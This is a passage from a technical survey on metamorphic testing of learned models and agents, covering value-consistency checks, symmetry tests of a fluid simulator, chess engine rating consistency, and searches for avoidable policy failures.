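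The relation that an easier state is worth at least as much as a harder one need not hold for V^π, the value of following a particular policy π. An agent that has learned to stop a puck by letting it hit a wall may do worse without the wall. A correct estimate of V^π will then be lower in the easier state, and the fault lies in the policy. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) use the relation to find such faults by comparing outcomes instead of estimates. If a policy fails from the easier state but not from the harder one, the failure was avoidable.

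Testers can also make the task harder. In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search simulated homes for objects. One of their relations requires that an agent with a stricter condition to meet should not need fewer steps, and they implemented it by narrowing the camera's field of view. This is a doubtful case of the ordering relation, because a narrower view shows less of the room but makes each object appear larger. The agent with the wide view therefore could not have done everything that the agent with the narrow view did. In one violation, the agent found a chair sooner with the narrow view, and they explain that the chair was easier to recognise because it filled more of the image.

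### Shortest paths

Some agents take a goal as an input and estimate the cost of reaching it. Let d(a, b) be the lowest expected cost of getting from state a to state b. Going from a to c by way of b is one way of getting from a to c, so the best way cannot cost more:

d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c).

Valieva and Banerjee prove that the lowest cost of getting from a to c is at most the lowest cost from a to b plus the lowest cost from b to c. They construct a policy that heads for b as well as possible and, on arrival, switches to heading for c. Its cost is at most that sum, and the best policy for reaching c does at least as well. If estimated costs break the inequality by m, at least one of the three estimates is off by m/3 or more. For example, estimates of 3 from a to b, 4 from b to c and 10 from a to c break it by 3, so one must be off by at least 1.

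The waypoint has to be a complete state, not just a location, because a car that reaches a junction at high speed may need longer for the next stretch than one that starts there at rest. Costs in opposite directions can also differ, since driving up a hill takes longer than driving down, so a correct estimate need not satisfy d(a, b) = d(b, a). Mathematicians call a distance without that requirement a *quasimetric*. The cost of going from a goal to itself need not be zero either. *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that in most standard tests the episode continues after the agent arrives. The agent may then have to leave the goal and come back, but the triangle inequality still holds.

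The tester must also check how an agent's values encode costs. If each step costs 1 until the agent arrives, a trip of L steps has the discounted cost (1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ), and the inequality applies directly to these costs. In the corridor, the agent instead receives a reward of 1 on arrival, so a trip of L steps has the value γ^(L−1), which is higher for shorter trips. Adding two such values is meaningless, so the matching relation multiplies them: V(a; c) ≥ γV(a; b)V(b; c), where V(a; c) is the optimal value of a when c is the only goal.

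*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) emphasises that the triangle inequality requires optimality, and shows that the costs of an ordinary policy may violate it. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that took 367 steps to reach a toilet in a simulated home, but only 113 when they gave it an intermediate goal first. An estimator that predicted both numbers perfectly would violate the triangle inequality.

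Valieva and Banerjee argue that such policies are extreme, and they prove that a policy's values obey the inequality if the policy makes steady enough progress. Their condition is demanding because it in effect requires the policy to fall short of the optimum by at least some amount c, and at most 2c, for every start and goal. A policy that is perfect for nearby goals but poor for distant ones does not meet this condition, and many partly trained agents probably have policies like that. For V^π, it is therefore safer to treat a violation of the inequality as evidence about the policy.

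Even then, a violation does not always mean the agent is at fault. In another of Wu and colleagues' cases, the agent was looking for a pillow, and the detour let it see more of the home, so it could skip a room later. The first route was longer than necessary, but the agent could not have known that without knowing where the pillow was. The inequality applies to an agent's expected cost given what it knows, so one lucky detour does not contradict it.

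Passing the triangle inequality test is weak evidence that a value estimate is correct. Wang, Torralba and colleagues prove that every quasimetric is the optimal cost function of some environment, so estimates can obey the triangle inequality everywhere and still describe the wrong environment. They also note that for a single fixed goal, any function of the state is the optimal value function of some environment. A tester therefore can't check single-goal values without knowing something about the environment, such as a symmetry or an obstacle that can be removed.

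### Checking values against the model

An agent with a world model has a second source of information about its values. It can read off V̂(s) directly, or it can roll the model forward for k steps, add up the predicted rewards and use the value estimate only for what comes after. For the true quantities, the two always agree:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1)r_(k−1) + γ^k V^π(s_k)].

Here E is the average over all the randomness, and s_k is the state after k steps. The source case is s, and the follow-up case is the state ŝ_k that the model predicts. For k = 1 this is the *Bellman equation*, the basis of most reinforcement learning.

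As with random dynamics, a tester has to average many rollouts, unless the model predicts expected rewards directly, as Muesli's does. Then only the agent's choice of actions is random, and Filos and colleagues found that one sampled action sequence was enough.

The rollout must also follow the policy whose value the agent estimates. For example, the policy that always moves right has a correct value of 0.729 for cell 2. If a planner instead rolls a perfect model two steps to the left, it predicts rewards of 0 and 1, worth 0.9. The mismatch of 0.171 comes from mixing two policies, not from an error in the model or the estimate. For optimal values, the rollout must use the best actions. With any other actions, the relation is an inequality in which the rollout's average score must not exceed V*(s).

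It can be hard to tell which policy a value estimate describes. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) trains a robot agent's value estimates on sums that start with recorded rewards the planner earned. After the recording ends, the sums continue with rewards the model predicts for the agent's learned policy. The resulting estimate mixes the two policies, so a tester should expect some mismatch whether the rollout follows the planner or the learned policy.

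To see what a mismatch means, suppose that nothing is random and k = 1. Write e_V for the error of the value estimate and e_r for the error of the predicted reward. Subtracting the true equation from the estimated one gives

V̂(s) − r̂₀ − γV̂(ŝ₁) = e_V(s) − e_r − γe_V(ŝ₁) − γ[V(ŝ₁) − V(s₁)].

The left side is the mismatch, which the tester can compute. The right side contains the error in the first value, the error in the reward, the error in the second value, and the effect of predicting the wrong next state. At least one of these four terms is a quarter of the mismatch or more, but the tester cannot determine which from the mismatch alone. The test also misses a wrong next state that has the same value as the right one, because the last term is then zero.

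The corridor shows how this check and the mirror test complement each other. For the first two rows of the table, we assume that the model is correct and that the agent has the right value, 1, for both cell 1 and cell 5. The one-step check then requires a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in cells 2 and 4.

| Estimates for cells 2 and 4 | Mirror test | One-step check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 and 0.60 | off by 0.25 | off by 0.05 and 0.30 |
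| 0.5 and 0.5 | passes | off by 0.40 in both |
| 0 in every cell, with all predicted rewards 0 | passes | passes |

The estimates in the second row are wrong by the same amount on both sides, which the mirror test cannot detect. Those in the last row are wrong everywhere, but they agree with a reward model that is wrong in the same way. Both tests would also pass if all the values and predicted rewards were doubled. One recorded reward from an end cell would reveal either error.

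Comparing results for several values of k can help locate a fault. Suppose the estimate for cell 2 is correct but the one for cell 1 is 0.5. The one-step check at cell 2 fails because 0.9 × 0.5 is 0.45, which doesn't match the estimate for cell 2. The two-step check passes because the rollout reaches the end of the corridor and no longer uses the estimate for cell 1. Together, these results point to an error in cell 1's estimate, unless two other errors cancel.

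Filos and colleagues turned these comparisons into a measure of how little an agent knows about a state. They calculated the value for each number of steps from 0 to 5 and took the standard deviation. In five video games with computer-generated levels, Muesli's estimates agreed well on the levels it had trained on and less well on new ones. With more training levels, its estimates on new levels disagreed less and its scores there improved. These results support treating a large mismatch as a sign of error. They are weaker evidence that a small mismatch means the estimates are correct, especially for an agent like Dreamer, which learns its values entirely from its own model's rollouts. Its values and model therefore come to agree whether or not the model is right.

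Other researchers have made agreement a goal of training. Filos and colleagues built on work from 2021 in which Farquhar and others trained a model and a value function to be consistent with each other on imagined data. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026), which trains one agent on many humanoid control tasks, uses this idea because separately trained reward and value predictors often disagree, and the gap grows along a rollout. It adds a penalty for disagreement that adjusts the values but never the reward predictor. This may well make planning more stable, but it makes the check a weaker test, because when the predicted reward is wrong, the penalty moves the value towards the wrong number. Filos and colleagues warn that solutions can be consistent but degenerate, like the zeros in the corridor, and they avoid such solutions by training both the model and the value function on real data.

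The one-step check is much stronger when the agent estimates values for many goals. Suppose a model of the corridor wrongly predicts that a step left from cell 3 leads to cell 4. With rewards at both ends, cells 2 and 4 have the same value, so the check passes despite the error. If the agent also estimates values for reaching cell 0 alone, cell 2 has a value of 0.9 and cell 4 has a value of 0.729. The check then compares cell 3's value of 0.81 with 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656, and fails because the two don't match.

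In *World Value Functions*, Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022) prove that in a deterministic environment, optimal values for every possible goal contain enough information to work out where each action leads. Their agent learns such values in a grid of four rooms and infers its dynamics model from them. Early in training, the values are poor and planning with the inferred model does harm. The agent therefore averages the squared one-step mismatch over nearby goals and plans only where this average is at most 0.00001.

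## When does a broken relation show that the model is wrong?

A violation shows that a model is wrong only if the rest of the test is sound. In the lander's mirror test, a violation could have several other causes. A steady wind makes the relation false. A tester who reflects the camera's latest frame but not the earlier ones gives the model an impossible history. If the tester reads the lander's position from a coarse image, rounding may explain the whole discrepancy. If the model samples its predictions at random, two runs can disagree even on the same input.

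### How often something else is to blame

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, generate tests for language models that grade text, and they ask three questions about every test. Is the relation true of what the grader is meant to measure (A)? Did the transformation make the intended change (Z)? Does the relation apply to this particular pair (I)? The probability that a test is valid is then

Pr(A, Z, I) = Pr(A) × Pr(Z | A) × Pr(I | A, Z).

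If each factor is 0.9, more than a quarter of the tests are invalid. The answer to the first question depends on the grader. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) measured how often violations are false alarms. They ran about 560,000 tests on three language models and checked 967 violations by hand. In 62% of these, the model had made a real mistake. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty transformation. For example, a transformation that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, so a different answer was little evidence of a mistake by the model. Other false alarms came from the program that compared the outputs, which sometimes treated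 two versions of "unknown" as different answers. Only one violation came from a relation that made no sense for its inputs.

Cho and colleagues expect fewer false alarms in ordinary software, where transformations are exact. Negating a number introduces no error, so if x² = (−x)² raised a false alarm, the relation itself would have to be wrong. The same is largely true for a world model that works on numerical states, so its tester should probably worry most about false relations. With camera images, the transformation can also introduce errors.

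Running a test again does not remove these errors, because the badly transformed input stays the same. Cho and colleagues ran each of 99,099 failing cases ten times in all. Among the cases they had checked by hand, 46% of the false alarms from faulty transformations failed every time, compared with 21% of the real mistakes.

The share of violations that are false alarms also depends on how good the model is. Suppose that 3% of pairs are invalid and produce a violation whatever the model does. If the model's own errors break the relation in another 12% of pairs, a fifth of all violations are false alarms. If the model improves until its errors break the relation in only 1% of pairs, three quarters of all violations are false alarms.

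### Screening relations for a fluid simulator

Li and colleagues turned such questions into a procedure and tried it on MeshGraphNets, a neural network that predicts how a fluid flows through a channel and past a cylinder. The network stores the fluid's velocity at the nodes of an irregular mesh, and neighbouring nodes exchange information. A candidate relation must meet the four conditions given earlier, which cover its basis, preconditions, boundaries and outputs, and tolerance.

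A relation that meets all four conditions is ready to run. If the preconditions or boundaries match only approximately, Li and colleagues keep the relation as a stress test, and treat its failures as weaker evidence that the model is wrong. They defer a relation if they cannot yet establish a tolerance larger than the measurement error, and reject it if it is plainly false for the case being tested.

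Each run then gets one of six verdicts. Besides pass and fail, these are:

- skipped, if a precondition is missing;
- out of domain, if the transformation led outside the validity domain;
- numerical-tolerance issue, if uncertainty about the threshold or the resolution could explain the discrepancy;
- inconclusive, if the records are insufficient.

A broken relation counts against the model only if the violation is large and the transformed case is inside or close to the validity domain. Two scores help to decide this, the size of the violation relative to the tolerance and the distance of the transformed case from the domain. For mirroring, the distance score is m/(m + 1), where m is the largest distance between a reflected node and its proper place, divided by the mesh's median edge length.

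### What the simulator got wrong

The network was accurate by the usual measure. Over nine recorded steps, its predicted velocities differed from the recorded ones by a median of 2.16% and at most 7.9%.

The network's structure guarantees that it passes the node-relabelling test, so Li and colleagues treat the exact pass as a check on the surrounding software, not as evidence of accuracy.

Mirroring was harder to test. In the real mesh, the cylinder sits 7.2 millimetres off centre and the reflected nodes do not land on existing ones, which gives a distance score of 0.51. Li and colleagues therefore ruled out exact mirroring and instead matched each reflected node with its nearest neighbour as a stress test. The network failed on all ten frames, with a median relative discrepancy of 0.737. This was about four times the error from the matching alone, but they still could not attribute the discrepancy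 to a fault in the network, because it might have amplified the mismatch in geometry.

To settle the question, they built a symmetric mesh of a channel without a cylinder. Every reflected node lands on another node to within 10⁻¹², so exact mirroring is a valid test on this mesh. The network failed it with a relative discrepancy of 1.10. By the half-discrepancy bound, at least one of the two predictions was off by 0.55 or more on the same scale. Controlling for the step that rescales the network's data only lowered the discrepancy from 1.1032 to 1.1014, so the cause is mostly the learned weights. Six trained versions of the network failed all 180 stress tests and all 18 exact tests. A different type of network, in which nodes do not exchange information, also failed every test of both kinds.

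The failure shows that the network has not learned the symmetry as a general rule. It doesn't show how large the errors are in normal use, because an empty channel is unlike anything in the training data. The 2% error is more relevant to an engineer who only simulates flow past cylinders. The ratio between 1.10 and 0.0216 is only a rough guide, since the two numbers describe different quantities. Failures on unfamiliar inputs are more worrying for a planner, which may search through states that its training data never covered.

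The engineer could run a fairer test by reflecting the cylinder and the mesh along with the flow, just as the lander's tester can reflect the wind. The cylinder would then be off centre on the other side, which is physically possible, and every node would have an exact counterpart. This channel is also much closer to the training data than an empty one.

### A rule that the reference data broke

Mass conservation raised another difficulty. In an incompressible fluid, as much must flow into any small region as flows out, so the *divergence* of the velocity, the net outflow per unit of volume, is zero. This is a single-output rule because it concerns one predicted flow, but Li and colleagues screened it in the same way. The divergence they calculated for the reference data was not zero either, so a strict test would have failed the correct answers.

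Any formula for divergence on a mesh is approximate. On nine progressively finer meshes, Li and colleagues found that the formula's error was almost exactly proportional to the spacing of the nodes. The reference data may also contain some real divergence, which they had not separated from the formula's error. They therefore deferred the absolute rule and checked instead that the divergence of the predicted flow was at most 1.5 times that of the reference flow. The network passed all 162 checks. This is weak evidence of mass conservation, since the reference flow may not conserve mass. The check also needs reference answers, which a metamorphic test is supposed to do without.

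The same rule gave a clear result where they could estimate the measurement error. They trained networks of another kind on two simpler equations with periodic boundaries, and these networks failed a conservation test in all 24 cases.

Li and colleagues also applied the four conditions to air flowing around a wing at close to the speed of sound. They rejected the zero-divergence rule because the air's density varied by a median factor of 2.25 across the region, and they rejected mirroring because the wing met the air at an angle. A tester who had copied both relations from the cylinder would have counted physically correct predictions as errors.

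### Which inserted faults each check exposed

To see what the checks could detect, Li and colleagues inserted ten faults into the software around the network, one at a time. The intact network already broke the mirror relation, so for that check they counted a fault as detected only if it changed the size of the violation by more than 50%.

| Check | Faults it exposed |
|---|---|
| Node relabelling | none |
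| Mirroring | swapped velocity components; scrambled mesh connections |
| Divergence relative to the reference flow | inflow set to zero; moving fluid at the walls; output left in the wrong units |
| None of the three | missing mesh connections; doubled output; reversed sign in the rollout; doubled step in the rollout; sideways velocity set to zero |

The checks complement each other, but together they exposed only 5 of the 10 faults. Li and colleagues wrote the faults themselves and describe the ones the checks caught as gross corruptions, so this rate is weak evidence of how well the checks would catch faults that occur in practice.

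They then repeated the experiment on the six trained versions, with 30 trials per fault. Four faults showed up in every trial and five in none. Mirroring exposed the scrambled connections in all 20 trials across four of the versions, but in none of the 10 trials across the other two, which were wider or deeper networks. A detection rate measured on one trained network may therefore not hold for another.

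When the fault set the sideways velocity to zero at only some nodes, the relabelling check exposed it every time, even with 99% of the nodes affected, because the fault picked nodes by their number. When it affected every node, no check exposed it, because renumbering doesn't change a field of zeros, and reflection only flips the sign of the sideways velocity, which leaves zero unchanged.

### How large a discrepancy to accept

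The missing connections changed the mirror violation by 32%, which the test missed because its threshold was 50%. A threshold of 30% would have caught them, but a lower threshold also flags more harmless variation. Zheng and colleagues describe the same trade-off in choosing a relation, where one that is too weak misses failures and one that is too strong raises false alarms.

A tester can derive a tolerance from the errors that the application can bear. Suppose that a prediction may be off by up to a, that the measurement of each output adds an error of up to m, and that the transformation preserves distances. Two acceptable predictions can then appear to differ by as much as

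2(a + m).

With any tolerance below this, the test may flag an acceptable model. At this tolerance, if the relation is true, every violation means that at least one prediction is off by more than a.

For the lander, let a be 5 centimetres and m be 2 centimetres, so the tolerance is 14 centimetres. A model that always predicts a landing point 6 centimetres too far to the right exceeds the acceptable error, but its mirror discrepancy is 12 centimetres, so it may well pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10 centimetres would catch this model if the measurements were accurate, but it would also flag some models that err by just under 5 centimetres, whenever the measurement errors added up.

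The measurement error depends on the relation. For node relabelling, Li and colleagues allow only for rounding. For approximate mirroring, they use the error from matching nodes, and for divergence, the formula's error on that mesh. They also fixed the thresholds for their repeated trials in advance, which matters because a tester who picks the tolerance after seeing the discrepancies can produce almost any verdict.

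### Models with random outputs

Ludwick and Hsiao handle randomness by widening the tolerance. If someone adds insults to a text, its toxicity score must not fall by more than ε, the tolerance for noise. This is simple, but a wide enough tolerance can hide a real error. Zheng and colleagues recommend repeating runs and comparing whole distributions, and they note that many studies of language models run each case only once or a few times.

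In the puck example, suppose that random gusts change the velocity at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The damped model includes the gusts but keeps its old error, so it predicts 0.9(v + u) + 0.5z, where z is a new random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Adding 2 to v should add 2 to the next velocity, but this model adds only 1.8 on average. The error of 0.2 is too small to detect in a single pair of independent predictions, because the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The tester needs about 200 pairs to reduce the standard error of the average difference to 0.05.

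The test needs far fewer runs if the tester starts both runs in a pair from the same random seed. Both runs then get the same z, which cancels, so a single pair reveals the error of exactly 0.2.

This works only if the same z has corresponding effects in both runs. In the mirror test, the same z pushes both pucks to the right, but a gust to the right becomes a gust to the left when reflected. Even the exact model, v + u + 0.5z, therefore violates the relation by |z|, so the tester also has to reverse the sign of z. In a large neural network, nobody may know which change to the random numbers corresponds to a reflection, and even a correct model may have no simple change that does.

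In that case the tester has to compare distributions, because comparing averages can miss a violation. Suppose a puck hits a post head-on and is equally likely to bounce left or right. If a model predicts this for the source case but predicts that the mirrored puck stops dead, the average sideways velocity is zero in both cases and only the spread differs. A standard method is to reflect one set of samples, pool it with the other, and repeatedly shuffle the pool into two new groups. If the shuffled groups rarely differ as much as the original ones, chance is an unlikely explanation for the original difference.

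"Rarely" often means less than 5% of the time. At that level, a perfect model tested on 1,000 source cases will still produce about 50 violations. The tester can require stronger evidence for each violation or retest the flagged cases with new samples. The tester can also report some results as inconclusive, as does AgentAssay, a tool for testing AI agents that Zheng and colleagues describe.

### What a clean result supports

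A test without violations does not show that none exist. Suppose that a fraction p of all possible pairs are violations and that the tester draws n pairs independently. The probability of finding no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For 200 pairs,

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015.

A violation rate of up to about 1.5% is therefore compatible with 200 clean pairs. For a large number n of clean pairs, the bound is close to 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean pairs.

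Pairs from the same rollout are rarely independent. If the 200 pairs come from 20 rollouts of ten pairs each, and all the pairs from a rollout pass or fail together, the tester has only 20 independent observations, and the bound rises to about 14%. When the dependence is weaker, a common approximation for the effective number of independent pairs is the number of pairs divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of pairs per rollout and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 200 pairs are equivalent to about 36 independent ones, and the bound is about 8%.

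The same caution applies to failures. The fluid simulator failed its first mirror stress test on all ten frames. If the frames were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be 69% to 100%. But the frames were consecutive, as Li and colleagues point out, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent frames would be.

The bound also holds only for source cases like those the tester sampled. If a planner selects states with high predicted rewards, the violation rate among those states may be quite different.

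### Where relations come from, and how many are false

According to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), testers usually guess relations, mine them or crowd-source them, so they cannot be sure that the relations are true. The paper argues that mathematical optimisation is a rare exception, because its theorems supply an unlimited number of relations. For example, removing a constraint can never make the best achievable result worse. Formal logic is another good source. *LGMT* (2026) derives 20 types of relation from it to test the reasoning of language models, and an audit of sampled reports suggests that few were false. Testers can also prove relations for a world model of a board game from the game's rules. For a robot or a lander, a proof holds only if its assumptions about the environment, such as still air, are true.

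Experts who know the environment supply most of the relations in use. Hiremath and colleagues propose an automatic search instead. For a program f that calculates the energy of ocean currents, they look for changes g to the input X that leave the output the same, by minimising

|f(g(X)) − f(X)| ÷ (|g(X) − g₀(X)|² × |g(X) − g₁(X)|² × …).

The numerator of the cost function is small if g barely affects the output. The denominator is small, which makes the cost large, if g resembles a change already on the search's list. That list starts with g₀, which changes nothing. Hiremath and colleagues warn that the relations found this way may not match any symmetry of the real ocean, although they could still be used to detect when a new version of the program behaves differently.

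A further problem is that a search run on a learned model finds relations that the model satisfies, whether or not the environment does. If the search also allowed the output to change, it could find that adding 1 to the damped puck's velocity adds 0.9 to the output. The damped model would always pass a test of that relation, and the correct model would fail it.

Language models can propose relations quickly, and several studies have counted how many are usable. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models propose relations for ten widely used software libraries. Of the 3,475 proposals, 3,318 were distinct, and two experienced testers agreed that 2,685 were applicable. That is 81% of the distinct proposals. The paper reports 77.3% because it divides by all 3,475 proposals, which counts duplicates as failures.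 The newest of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.2, did best. Newer models have since superseded all three, so current models may well do better.

The rate looks worse in physics. Li and colleagues asked three language models to propose relations for the fluid simulator without showing them the four conditions. Other models judged the 25 proposals by majority vote, accepting 4, keeping 2 as stress tests, rejecting 13 and deferring 6. So 76% were rejected or deferred, though a deferred relation may still be true. In a separate trial with eight proposals, a panel of models judged seven valid, but its members agreed little more than chance would predict. The share of valid relations evidently depends heavily on who judges them and how strictly.

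Human experts can be lenient when they judge relations. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (Zhang, Towey and colleagues, 2025), experts scored five relations that GPT-4 proposed for an automated parking system. One relation required the system to adapt to a car of different dimensions and still park safely. The experts gave it 4 out of 5 for correctness, although it is false for any car too long for the space.

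More guidance can help a language model find metamorphic relations. Zheng and colleagues combined the model's self-checks with expert feedback to find relations for a reactor-safety program. Their method recovered all 44 relations that experts had already identified and found 24 more.

A relation can also pass review and still be false in a corner case. Qian and colleagues accepted one for YAML, a text format for configuration files. It required that adding spaces, tabs or blank lines to the end of a file should not change how a program reads it. The resulting test reported 141 failures in three hours, all of them false alarms, because YAML treats trailing whitespace as part of the content in certain blocks of text. ChatGPT then restricted the test to files that end with a line break. This removed the original kind of failure, but three more hours of testing produced 162 new failures, which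 Qian and colleagues also consider false alarms.

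## What have the tests found in agents that plan or act with learned components?

Few researchers have tested a planner's own predictions. Most compare what an agent does in related situations, which is easier because anyone can observe actions. But a bad action can come from the agent's model, its values, its perception or a search that stopped too early, and the action alone rarely shows which.

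### A planner for a strategy game

Lam and colleagues ran the most direct test of a planner's learned dynamics and values. Their agent plays Tug-of-War, a two-player game built on the StarCraft II engine. The map has a top lane and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at their end of each lane. Every 30 seconds they choose which buildings to buy for one of the lanes. The buildings produce soldiers, which march towards the enemy and fight without further orders. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins.

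The agent searches two steps ahead with three learned components. A dynamics model predicts the state 30 seconds later from the current state and both players' purchases. A value function estimates the probability of winning from a state. The third component ranks the possible purchases, of which there can be thousands, so that the search considers at most 20 of the agent's own and 10 of its opponent's.

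This agent won 80% to 90% of its games against agents that do not plan with a model. Lam and colleagues examined one game that it lost. They put the 103,520 predicted transitions from the searches at the game's 29 decision points into a database and queried it for impossible events. A base can never regain health in this game, but the enemy's top base did in 26,540 of the transitions, about a quarter, and the agent's own top base did in 2,403. They also found 663 predicted states with an immortal, an expensive kind of soldier, on the field although the agent had no building that could produce one. Of these states, 611 came from the last search before the defeat. The same query for banelings, which are cheaper and which the agent buys more often, returned only two states. The developers suspect that the agent had too little experience with immortals.

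All of these counts come from single-output rules. The method's metamorphic rules are its symmetry rules, which cover the lane swap described earlier and a similar swap of the two players. Lam and colleagues report no violation counts for them. Their figures therefore show that the dynamics model had not learned a basic rule of the game, but not that a metamorphic relation would have revealed this. For example, a model that wrongly restores health in the same way in both lanes would pass the lane-swap test.

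The counts don't explain the defeat either. An agent that makes many such errors may still win most of its games, and without the same counts for games it won, nobody can tell whether the errors were unusually common in this defeat. Some errors are also small. In one example, a base's health goes from 1,991 to 1,994 points, out of a maximum of 2,000.

To test whether other people could write such rules, Lam and colleagues recruited seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning but had never seen the game or the agent. After a half-hour tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules. Of their 126 rules, 98 were sound, meaning that they follow from how the game works. Another 12 were suspicious, meaning that they usually hold, so a violation only deserves a closer look. The remaining 16 were unsound, so their violations would be false alarms.

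Only 22 of the 110 sound or suspicious rules were symmetry rules, and 8 of those concerned the predicted probability of winning. The students' single-output rules also exposed errors in the values. For example, the agent's estimates broke the rule that an agent cannot win in the top lane when its top base has no health left.

The method needs readable states. In Tug-of-War, a state lists the buildings, the health of the bases, and the number of soldiers of each kind in each quarter of each lane, so a student can refer to any of these by name.

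### Value estimates in chess

A chess engine knows the rules of chess and doesn't have to learn the dynamics, so tests of an engine concern only its evaluations and its search. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human. It combines a learned network with a search and rates a position from −1, a loss for the player to move, to 1, a win. They checked four relations:

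- If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board must not change the rating.
- Giving each player the other's mirrored position must not change the rating for the player to move.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it must not change that player's prospects.
- Playing the move that Leela recommends must not change them much either.

The relations about moves are versions of the one-step check that compares values with a model. Here the dynamics are exact, and there is no reward until the game ends.

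| Relation | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Players exchanged | 400,000 | 0.07% | below 0.01% |

By the half-discrepancy bound, a difference of more than 0.5 means at least one rating is off by more than 0.25. The rates in the top row are not directly comparable with the others because Fluri and colleagues generated the positions for that row at random, without the pawns that nearly all master games have, and recorded the largest difference over seven transformations of each board.

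Some violations exposed bad decisions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

Searching eight times as many positions before each rating reduced the number of violations by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Because the search produces the ratings, a violation doesn't show whether the network was wrong or the search was too short. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to increase the discrepancy. It found up to nine times as many violations as random sampling. The violation rate on random positions can therefore be far lower than the rate on positions that some search has selected.

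Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), however, conclude from a replication study, *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, that metamorphic testing is not yet effective at finding faults in Stockfish, another leading engine. They found that changing the parameters or the set of positions can drastically alter the results, and they warn that testers must check each relation against the specifics of chess. The two studies are compatible, because two ratings can disagree even if the program has no fault. An engine's rating of a position is an approximation that improves with more search.

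### Failures that a better policy would avoid

When a car crashes in a test, the traffic may have made the crash unavoidable. Eniser and colleagues separate such cases from real faults with the ordering relation described earlier. If the same policy succeeds from a harder state, the failure was avoidable. They tested trained policies in three simulated games and ran each experiment eight times for up to 24 hours.

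| Game | What makes a state easier | Avoidable failures found, average per run |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a two-lane highway | Removing a car ahead | 71.2 |
| Landing a spacecraft | Lowering the ground | 59.1 |
| Walking on two legs | Smoothing the terrain | 13.3 |

Their tool first collects a varied pool of test states. It starts from an initial state or one already in the pool, takes a random number of steps, and keeps the resulting state if it is far enough from every state in the pool. On some of these walks, the tool samples actions from the policy under test. Without this, it found only 22.5 avoidable failures in the landing game, because random actions too often lead to states from which no policy could land. Dropping the distance requirement raised the number to 336, but the failures were more alike.

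Whenever the policy fails in a pool state, the tool tries up to 500 harder versions of that state, for example with one more car, and looks for one in which the policy succeeds. The changes have to be small, since a policy that fails at a task rarely succeeds at a much harder one. The tool can also start from pool states in which the policy succeeds and look for failures in easier versions, and this found many more cases.

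The highway game is simple enough to compute which failures were avoidable. There were 79.8 avoidable failures on average, and the relation found 89% of them. In the landing game, a search showed that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a fault would have at least doubled the number of faults.

Both runs in a pair use the same random seed, so the same traffic appears in both. But a crash may be avoidable only by a driver who knows which cars are about to appear. Eniser and colleagues therefore also estimated the probability of failure from 50 runs per state. In the landing game, these estimates confirmed 98% of the faults found with a single seed.

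These policies don't plan with a world model. Applied to a planner, the same test would show that a better plan existed, but not whether the planner missed it because of the model, the values or the search. The test can still bound the correct values. If nothing is random and the rewards are the same in both versions, the optimal value of the easier state is at least the reward that the agent collected from the harder one, so any lower estimate of that optimal value is wrong.

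Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, make such bounds more precise for planning problems without randomness. Let h\*(s) be the lowest cost of reaching the goal from state s. From a machine-readable description of the problem, their program computes a number D(s, t) that satisfies

D(s, t) ≤ h\*(s) − h\*(t).

If D is positive, t is easier than s by at least that much. If D is negative, t may be harder, but by no more than the absolute value of D. Suppose t has an obstacle that s lacks, and going around it adds at most 2 to the cost, so D(s, t) = −2. If the policy reaches the goal from s at a cost of 7, there must be a plan from t that costs at most 9. A policy whose plan from t costs 10 is then not optimal, and an agent that estimates the lowest cost from t at more than 9 is wrong. Eisenhut and colleagues found faulty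 decisions much faster this way than by searching for better plans. However, their program needs an exact description of every action, which agents with learned dynamics usually don't have.

Gross and colleagues demonstrated their testing tool on CartPole using a method from Eniser and colleagues. They made states easier by reducing the angle between the pole and the vertical, and found more than 100 cases in which the policy balanced the pole from the larger angle but not from the smaller one. This relation needs a precondition about velocity, because a pole that leans right while swinging left is already returning to upright. If the tester sets it upright but keeps its velocity, it swings past the vertical and may be harder to balance. A failure in such a pair could therefore be a false alarm. Even a real failure would show only a fault in the policy, since the test does not check any predicted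 state or value.

### Rules taken from the agent itself

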